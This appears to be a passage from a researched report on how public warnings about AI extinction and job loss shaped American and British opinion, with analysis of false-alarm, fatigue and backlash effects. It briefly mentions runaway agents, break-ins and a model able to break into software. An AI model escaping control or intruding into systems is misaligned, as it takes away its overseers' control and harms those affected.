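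The Observatory surveyed only about 300 people each time, through a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be chance. The jump from 24 to 34 percent probably isn't. The Observatory warns that some people didn't take the question seriously and that the 34 percent means little by itself. The pace of the rise is more informative. Awareness grew by 8 points over the 16 months that included the pause letter and the extinction statement, and by 10 points in well under a year in 2026. The Observatory makes a sensible guess that more capable models and the summer's runaway agents caused the recent jump.

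Awareness of AI as an extinction risk also rose in Britain, where pollsters asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 5 percent chose AI in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent just after the extinction statement. No other cause rose in the 15 months after February 2022. But only about one in ten people expected human extinction in their lifetimes, and that share had not risen from a year earlier. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter also appeared in those 15 months, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the statement.

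### Worry

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest American series, asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) track how many people think AI does more harm than good. YouGov (2025) has repeatedly asked the most direct question, how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

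| Question | Percentage of Americans |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38 (December 2022), 52 (August 2023), 51 (August 2024), 50 (June 2025), 52 (June 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 (April 2023), 43 (November 2023), 36 (late 2024), 37 (March 2025), 43 (June 2025) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40 (2023), 31 (2025), 39 (2026) |
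| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44 (April 2025), 55 (March 2026) |

The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. GPT-4, the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement all came out in those months, while many people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, so their effects can't be separated. The share has hardly moved since, even after "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" and the job-loss essays. But Pew's question would miss some changes, because people who were already more concerned than excited would give the same answer if they became much more concerned.

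Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell after the spring of 2023. YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 Americans on April 3, 2023, days after the pause letter, and found that 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. There seems to be no comparable poll from before the letter, but if the warnings of 2023 did raise this fear, the effect had faded by the end of 2024.

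The results of these polls depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Eleven days after the April survey, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 Americans. It estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI, and that 9 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. Someone can consider extinction very unlikely and still tell a pollster that the possibility concerns them, so the 46 percent doesn't mean that nearly half the country expected it. In a follow-up that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

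After Coxon's thread, news reports said most Americans feared that AI could end humanity. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on September 16. Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll with a similar result, though both reports may concern the same survey. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. These polls can't show that the thread raised anyone's fears, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question just before it.

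The clearest change since 2023 is among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The comparison skips the years in between, so much of the rise may have come before the thread. Conservatives could read the same warnings, so something else must explain why only liberals became more worried. One possible reason is the Trump administration's embrace of the AI industry. The parties already differed in March, when 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans told Quinnipiac University that they were very concerned about AI.

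### Polls taken before and after each text

The table pairs each of the main viral texts with the nearest American polls that used the same wording on both sides of it.

| Viral text | Polls before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 and April 2023 | Naming AI as an extinction risk: 7 to 12 percent |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | YouGov, April and November 2023 | Concerned about extinction: 46 to 43 percent |
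| "Situational Awareness", June 2024 | Pew Research Center, August 2023 and August 2024 | More concerned than excited: 52 to 51 percent |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | YouGov, March and June 2025 | Concerned about extinction: 37 to 43 percent |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Quinnipiac University, April 2025 and March 2026 | More harm than good: 44 to 55 percent |
| Shumer and Citrini, February 2026 | Quinnipiac University, April 2025 and March 2026 | Workers who fear AI will make their jobs obsolete: 21 to 30 percent |
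| Coxon's thread, September 2026 | None found | Unknown |

The polls taken before and after the "AI 2027" scenario are the closest together, but each had a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance could explain much of the 6-point rise in fear between them. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society had also been rising before the scenario was published, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025, and it reached 47 percent in June. Six percent of American adults is about 16 million people, and fewer than a million visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, so it could have moved opinion that far only through press coverage.

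Polls differ on whether people became more worried about their jobs around the time of the job-loss essays. In Quinnipiac University's polls, fear for one's own job rose by 9 points between April 2025 and March 2026. But YouGov (2026) found that 36 percent of workers were concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI at the start of April 2026, compared with 35 percent in both July 2023 and June 2025. Shumer's and Citrini's essays therefore made no visible difference to YouGov's figure.

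Views about other people's jobs moved more consistently. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent in Quinnipiac University's polls, from 73 to 79 percent in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026, and from 64 to 71 percent in Pew Research Center's between August 2024 and June 2026. The essays were published during all three periods, but so were many months of news about layoffs and weak hiring. In a YouGov (2026) poll taken February 13 to 16, days after Shumer's post, most people expected fewer jobs. There doesn't seem to be a matching survey from the first week of February, which would have been the best test of his essay's effect.

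### Support for rules

Most Americans wanted more regulation as soon as pollsters began asking regularly. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. In a YouGov survey that spring, 75 percent wanted more regulation and 4 percent wanted less. By the end of September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac.

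These series start too late to measure the effect of the 2023 letters, but the British survey from that year can be compared with earlier figures. YouGov found that just after the extinction statement, 64 percent of Britons said the government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44 percent a year earlier and 27 percent in 2016. ChatGPT may explain much of this increase too, but support for government preparation clearly grew in the year of the warnings.

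Many people also want AI to develop more slowly. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 59 percent said it was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, 64 percent told AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, that it was developing too fast. The polls used different questions and samples, so this is weak evidence of a rise. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported ten days after Coxon's thread that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

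Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence on how individual people's views changed. The center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026, and again in June and July. Across its full samples, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65 to 68 percent, and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42 to 39 percent. Both changes are small enough to be chance. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, so fights over local building sites apparently changed more minds in those four months than any general argument about AI did.

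### Why so few voters rank AI highly

The gap between worrying about AI and ranking it as a top issue is widest in a poll that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off their list, so only about 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. They were roughly a third of the voters who ranked AI highly, hardly more than the share of all voters who expected extinction, so most of those who ranked it highly must have had some other reason for caring about it.

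The headline is a little unfair, because voters could name only two issues and may fear AI without ranking it that high. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, for example, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Another possible explanation is that some people say extinction is likely because a pollster asked, and then don't think about it again. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

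No polling series seems to have tracked AI's salience with the same wording from 2022 to 2026. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The Argument's poll came a year later but before the July break-ins and Coxon's thread, so AI may rank higher now.

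Online searches are a rough substitute for repeated measurements of how much AI matters to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blamed a chatbot for his death.

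### Which warnings move people?

Trippenbach and colleagues tested this directly in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people give everything a high score.

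Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to respond to dangers they have never experienced. The test didn't examine these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, so a dislike of thinking about death can't fully explain extinction's low ranking.

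This method only ranks messages against each other. A message can come last and still persuade people, and three sentences may not represent a theme fairly. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or call a legislator. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The team worked for advocacy and campaign organisations, which had an interest in finding a message that works but no obvious interest in finding that extinction messages don't. Coxon's thread was about extinction and spread further than any message about jobs. That complicates the team's conclusion, although attracting views is much easier than getting people to act.

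A longer argument can change some minds, at least briefly. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's answers before and after the event.

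Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by choosing from a set of ranges. The median answer was 40 to 60 percent before the talk and 60 to 80 percent afterwards. The average rose by only 6 points, and the median's apparent 20-point jump mostly reflects the width of the ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

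The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it started was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About half of the roughly 180 people present didn't complete both surveys. There was no comparison group and no later follow-up, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Both authors had been on stage, and one of them, Soares, runs an organisation that exists to make this argument. They acknowledge most of the design's weaknesses, including that people may have felt pressure to agree. The study is decent evidence that an hour of discussion can move interested newcomers, but it doesn't show how people react to a thread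 they scroll past.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

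Participants then rated several dangers. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the average differences. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, reused measures from the first two.

| Rating after reading about extinction | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
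|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | 0.28 higher | 0.25 higher |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | 0.18 higher | 0.12 higher, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | 0.36 higher, possibly chance | 0.07 higher, possibly chance |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | 0.42 lower, borderline | 0.11 higher, possibly chance |

One result fits the critics' claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible but didn't reliably reduce concern about bias or lost jobs.

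Some readers thought this settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she discussed her paper in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. She said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones.

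Her caution is right, because the experiments measured people's ratings just after they read five headlines, and years of news coverage might work differently. People can also rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas.

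The critics worried mainly that the warnings would distract institutions, which a survey of the public can't measure. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the distraction argument, but concede that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. To test whether institutions were distracted, researchers would have to compare how agencies and legislatures divided their money, staff and hearings before and after the warnings. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as the change of government that came before Britain's institute stopped focusing on bias.

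## Do overstated warnings cause disbelief, fatigue or backlash?

More Americans now think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but the polls don't show whether old warnings have made new ones harder to believe. Critics who claim this often compare people who write AI warnings to the boy who cried wolf. That fable describes the false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones from the same source did not come true. Fatigue comes from repetition, and can weaken warnings even when they have always been right. Backlash is organised or partisan opposition to a message, and it can begin before anyone knows whether the message is right.

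Disbelief, fatigue and backlash need different responses. A forecaster with a bad record needs to make more accurate forecasts, and one whose readers are bored needs something new to say. Neither remedy will help much against a political party that has decided to oppose the message.

### What a false alarm should cost

A warning should change someone's mind less if the person giving it often warns when there is no danger. Suppose a danger is real in 10 percent of cases, and an expert warns about 90 percent of the dangerous cases and 30 percent of the safe ones. In 1,000 cases, she gives 90 correct warnings and 270 false ones. By Bayes's rule, her warning should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10 percent to 90 ÷ (90 + 270), or 25 percent.

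If listeners come to think that she gives warnings in 60 percent of the safe cases, they will expect 540 false warnings instead of 270. The same warning then raises their estimate only to 90 ÷ (90 + 540), or about 14 percent, even though she knows as much as before.

A single mistake shouldn't reduce her credibility much. Suppose a listener thinks her rate of false warnings is equally likely to be 30 or 60 percent. A warning would raise this listener's estimate of the risk to about 18 percent. After one clear false alarm, the next warning would raise it to about 17 percent, and after three, to 15 percent. Someone who stops listening after one failed forecast is overreacting, and a forecast that isn't yet due shouldn't count against her at all.

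Listeners can also come to expect more false warnings from someone without seeing her make a mistake. If they think she profits from sounding the alarm, they will expect her to do it whether or not there is a danger. The charge that extinction warnings are advertising can therefore reduce trust in those warnings even when no forecast has failed.

Whether the fall from 25 to 14 percent changes what people should do depends on the stakes. A precaution that reliably works is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. If it costs a fifth as much as the loss, it is worth taking at a 25 percent chance but not at 14 percent. For a loss as large as human extinction, a 14 percent chance would justify almost any precaution that worked.

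### Tornadoes and icy roads

Tornado warnings are a good test of the false-alarm effect, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon knows whether a tornado came. About three in four American warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal.

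That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Researchers who asked people what they did got mixed results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents within a month of severe weather. A county's actual share of false alarms helped predict whether people took protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. If people don't know their county's record, it is hard to see how they could have learned from it to distrust the sirens.

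*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted who took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But about 88 percent of warnings were false in the average respondent's county, so the survey included few people with reliable warnings for comparison.

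An experiment avoids these problems by controlling the record that people see. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) asked students to manage a simulated road-maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of play money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised them to salt whenever the chance of a freeze reached a threshold that differed between groups. Salting was worthwhile once that chance reached 20 percent. Half of those who got advice also saw the chance of a freeze. The table covers the same 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing, and shows trust on a scale from 1 to 6.

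| Threshold for advising salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 56 | 38 (68 percent) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20 percent | 45 | 29 (64 percent) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30 percent | 30 | 18 (60 percent) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40 percent | 15 | 8 (53 percent) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer, consistent with the fable. But raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent did not reliably change trust, whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability helped more. At the 20 percent threshold, it made people more likely to follow the advice and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991 (the best possible was $920). The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision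 Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), concludes that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions.

False alarm rates in the experiment ranged only from 53 to 68 percent, so a larger difference might have had a larger effect. In another of LeClerc's experiments, people who first saw a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. If that applies outside the laboratory, careless early warnings about AI could do lasting harm to trust.

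### Has anyone discounted an AI warning because an earlier one failed?

There are few clear false alarms about AI to study, because most warnings either gave no date or gave one that hasn't arrived. The exceptions are minor, such as the coding score that "AI 2027" predicted by mid-2025 and Shumer's comparison with February 2020.

Good evidence of a false-alarm effect among officials would be a case in which an official took an earlier warning seriously and later cited its failure as the reason for rejecting a new one. No known case meets that standard. For voters, good evidence would be an experiment in which some people read about a failed AI warning before rating a new one, but there seems to be no such experiment.

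The closest example of overstated warnings causing disbelief is Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, who dismissed imminent AGI after GPT-5 disappointed in August 2025 and was reportedly angry at having been misled. But the forecasts he rejected were for later dates, the administration already opposed safety rules, and much of the disappointment came from OpenAI's publicity. Less than a year later, the same administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into software, as a security risk, so whatever officials had concluded from GPT-5 did not stop them from acting.

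Opponents do use old warnings as arguments, which is different from the warnings causing disbelief, fatigue or backlash. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, responded by citing the 2023 pause letter and noting that "humans are still around" and unemployment was only 4.3 percent. The letter had set no date for a catastrophe, so three years of survival can't refute it. The group also said, three months before Coxon's thread, that most people who had predicted extinction had retreated to predicting job losses.

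The group's main objection was that rival governments would not trust one another to pause, and that nobody could force a powerful one to comply. It had argued this about a year and a half earlier. The objection had nothing to do with failed predictions, so the group would presumably have opposed Anthropic's proposal even if the 2023 letter had never existed. The old letter gave the group an easy way to open its argument, and this may have persuaded some readers, but nobody has shown that it did.

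Coxon's huge audience is some evidence against general disbelief, since people still read his warning after more than three years of others. But the false-alarm effect concerns repeated warnings from one source, and most people had never heard of Coxon. His success doesn't show whether they would still listen to the Future of Life Institute.

### Fatigue

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of why public interest in a problem fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

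1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost, and that some people benefit from leaving things as they are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or prefer not to think about it, and another issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but usually more than it did at the start, because organisations founded during the second stage survive.

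Downs thought interest in a problem could fade even if every warning about it was true. This was most likely when most people did not suffer from the problem in daily life, and when its causes also benefited a majority or a powerful minority. Both conditions fitted AI well in 2023, when few people had lost anything to it and many enjoyed using it.

The polls partly fit Downs's cycle. Americans' fear that AI would end the human race faded after the spring of 2023 but had largely returned by June 2025. The cycle allows for such a recovery if something new happens, but we would not expect one from repeated warnings alone. Britain's testing institute illustrates the cycle's last stage, because it began during the alarm of 2023 and kept working after political interest had moved elsewhere.

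Attention also hasn't fallen with each new warning, as it should have if repetition were wearing people out. Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February 2026 drew fewer views than Jan Leike's in 2024, but Coxon's then drew far more than either with much the same message. The break-ins that summer had given people a new reason to pay attention, which ended any fatigue there was.

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement by late 2025. That looks like indifference rather than fatigue, since people have to take an interest in a subject before they can tire of it. In Congress, attention fell quickly after Coxon's thread, but the senators gave reasons that had little to do with fatigue, such as disagreement over state laws and an approaching election.

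### Do frightening messages make people resist?

Organised backlash is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but psychologists have tested whether fear makes individuals reject a message, and those people might then join a backlash. In an influential theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If they decide it isn't or couldn't, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. They try to reduce the danger if they think both are true, but otherwise they try to reduce their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

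*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, combined the results of more than 100 articles and found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more but also provoked more resistance. A later French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), gives the size of each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The strength of the appeal correlated at 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour, compared with 0.20 for defensive reactions. Resistance was greatest when a message was frightening but gave people little reason to think they could do anything about the threat.

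A larger review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. It covered 248 samples with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw one ahead of about 61 percent of those who didn't. Messages worked better if they asked for something people had to do only once, or if they told people that an action was feasible and effective. Messages without such reassurance worked less well but did not backfire.

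The two reviews are compatible, because a message can make a few people defensive and still persuade the average person. The dispute is mainly practical. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, which summarises six such reviews, concludes that telling people how to cope matters more than telling them about the threat.

These studies mostly concern health, where a frightened person can stop smoking or book a test. Most alarm texts about AI don't give readers a comparable action to take. Coxon's first post contained no proposal, and an ordinary reader of Yudkowsky's article can't shut down a data centre. Witte and Allen's account suggests that frightening people without giving them an effective way to respond is most likely to produce denial, while Tannenbaum and colleagues' account suggests that it only makes the message less persuasive.

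Tannenbaum and colleagues also cast doubt on one explanation for the weak appeal of extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that people avoid reminders of death, based on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Of the 248 samples in the review, 89 had seen messages that mentioned death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about when mentioning death should help or hurt, and found no support for any of them.

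### Dire messages about climate change

Climate change resembles AI more closely, because no individual can prevent it. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire messages made some people more sceptical of global warming. They gave 97 students a news article that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions, according to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* (2010). Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed that the world is basically just. In a second experiment, with 45 volunteers, the researchers prompted some to think of the world as just, and these volunteers reacted to a frightening video with more scepticism.

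The samples behind this result were far too small to show that alarm backfires in general, though people still cite it as evidence. The two researchers were among those who later called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect an effect reliably, and proposed replications with 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

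Larger experiments suggest short messages have little effect in either direction. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence for three well-known strategies in five replications. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The effects hardly differed between political parties.

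In a large experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), messages about dire consequences raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12 percent, more than any other type of message. But the same messages lowered support for climate policy among sceptics, and people who saw them planted fewer trees. If AI warnings work the same way, the versions most likely to go viral also harden opponents.

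### Backlash in the AI record

There is much better evidence of backlash against AI warnings than of a false-alarm effect or fatigue. Andreessen wrote his 2023 essay in reply to such warnings, Vance and Sacks attacked people who asked for safety rules, and President Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

The backlash seems to have come mainly from politicians and investors, with no clear sign of it among conservative voters. In YouGov's comparison of 2023 and 2026, conservatives' fear that AI would end humanity hardly changed, while liberals' fear rose sharply. If the warnings had backfired among conservatives, their fear should have fallen. The warnings may have failed to persuade them, or party leaders may have offset any increase in fear the warnings caused.

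Overstatement doesn't explain this opposition well. Andreessen objected most strongly to the extinction claim, which no event had refuted. The campaign against SB 1047 attacked a bill that named specific harms and contained no forecast. The campaigners also made overstated claims. More careful wording would have given opponents less to quote, but companies would still have fought a law that could cost them money.

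### Hype and broken promises

Exaggerated promises may have damaged trust in the AI industry more than exaggerated claims of danger have, and there is some direct evidence for this. Sanders's office justified the proposed ban on superintelligence partly by accusing Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of neglecting their safety promises, and the organisers of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic cited promises it had dropped. Both used a company's own words as a reason not to trust it, but no official has used a failed warning in this way.

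Trust in the companies was already low before the incidents of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a five-country survey from June 2025 in which 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. The survey doesn't show why. Sanders had distrusted large companies for decades, so their broken promises probably confirmed his opinion more than they changed it.

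People who think an AI company exaggerates its products will suspect it of exaggerating their dangers too, since both make the technology sound powerful. The Internet Governance Project, for instance, asked whether Anthropic was sincere about consulting outsiders. Warnings from independent researchers should attract less suspicion, but the public may not distinguish them from company warnings.

### The cost of saying too little

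A forecaster can avoid false alarms by almost never warning anyone, but people notice missed dangers too. In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who considered tornado warnings inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes contributed to the loss of trust.

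In LeClerc's experiment, the program with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezes. People who used it made the recommended choice no more often than people who got no advice.

The Bayesian example shows the same trade-off. If the expert becomes more cautious and warns about only 50 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of safe ones, each warning raises a listener's estimate from 10 to about 36 percent. But she now misses half of the dangers, and her silence lowers the estimate only to about 6 percent, compared with under 2 percent before. Simmons and Sutter found a similar balance with tornadoes. Forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

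People who underestimated AI or played it down have had plenty of chances to lose the public's trust. Superforecasters underestimated recent progress, and Sacks and Krishnan dismissed the alarm less than a year before their own government arranged to test new models. It isn't clear that any of them lost trust as a result, and no poll seems to have asked whether people now have less trust in those who played down AI.

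### How to state an uncertain danger

LeClerc and Joslyn mainly advise giving people a probability along with a recommendation. A bare instruction implies a certainty that the forecaster doesn't have, so each false alarm looks like a mistake. Someone told there is a 30 percent chance of ice should expect clear roads most of the time. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* supports this with two experiments, in which people understood a tornado's likelihood better and trusted the warning more when it included probabilities than when it showed only the outline of the warned area. However, colour-coding caused some misunderstandings.

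Giving people a probability can also make them too relaxed. In one of LeClerc's experiments, salting roads was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was about 17 percent or more. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, people who saw the number salted less than people who saw only a temperature forecast, apparently because they took a one-in-five chance to mean that nothing would happen. Many estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are lower than one in five.

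LeClerc suggested comparing an unlikely danger with its normal level. One estimate he cited puts a smoker's risk of lung cancer at only about 1.25 percent, which sounds small until people learn that it is almost six times a non-smoker's risk. He also warned that such comparisons can make people overcautious. Comparisons of this kind are little use for extinction by AI, which has no normal level. It would be better to state how likely the danger would have to be to justify a particular precaution, so that readers can tell whether "5 percent" is high.

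Dates need the same care, because many readers misunderstood the year in the title of "AI 2027". In November 2026, its authors gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028. That range is much harder to misread, though it is also harder to fit in a headline.

Even a clear probability can be almost impossible to check. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Suppose he had said exactly 10 percent and a rival had said 1 percent. If people are still alive in 2036, the rival will have given that outcome a 99 percent chance and Hubinger 90 percent, which favours the rival by a factor of only 1.1. To earn or lose trust before then, both would have to publish forecasts about smaller, uncertain events that would be settled within a year or two.
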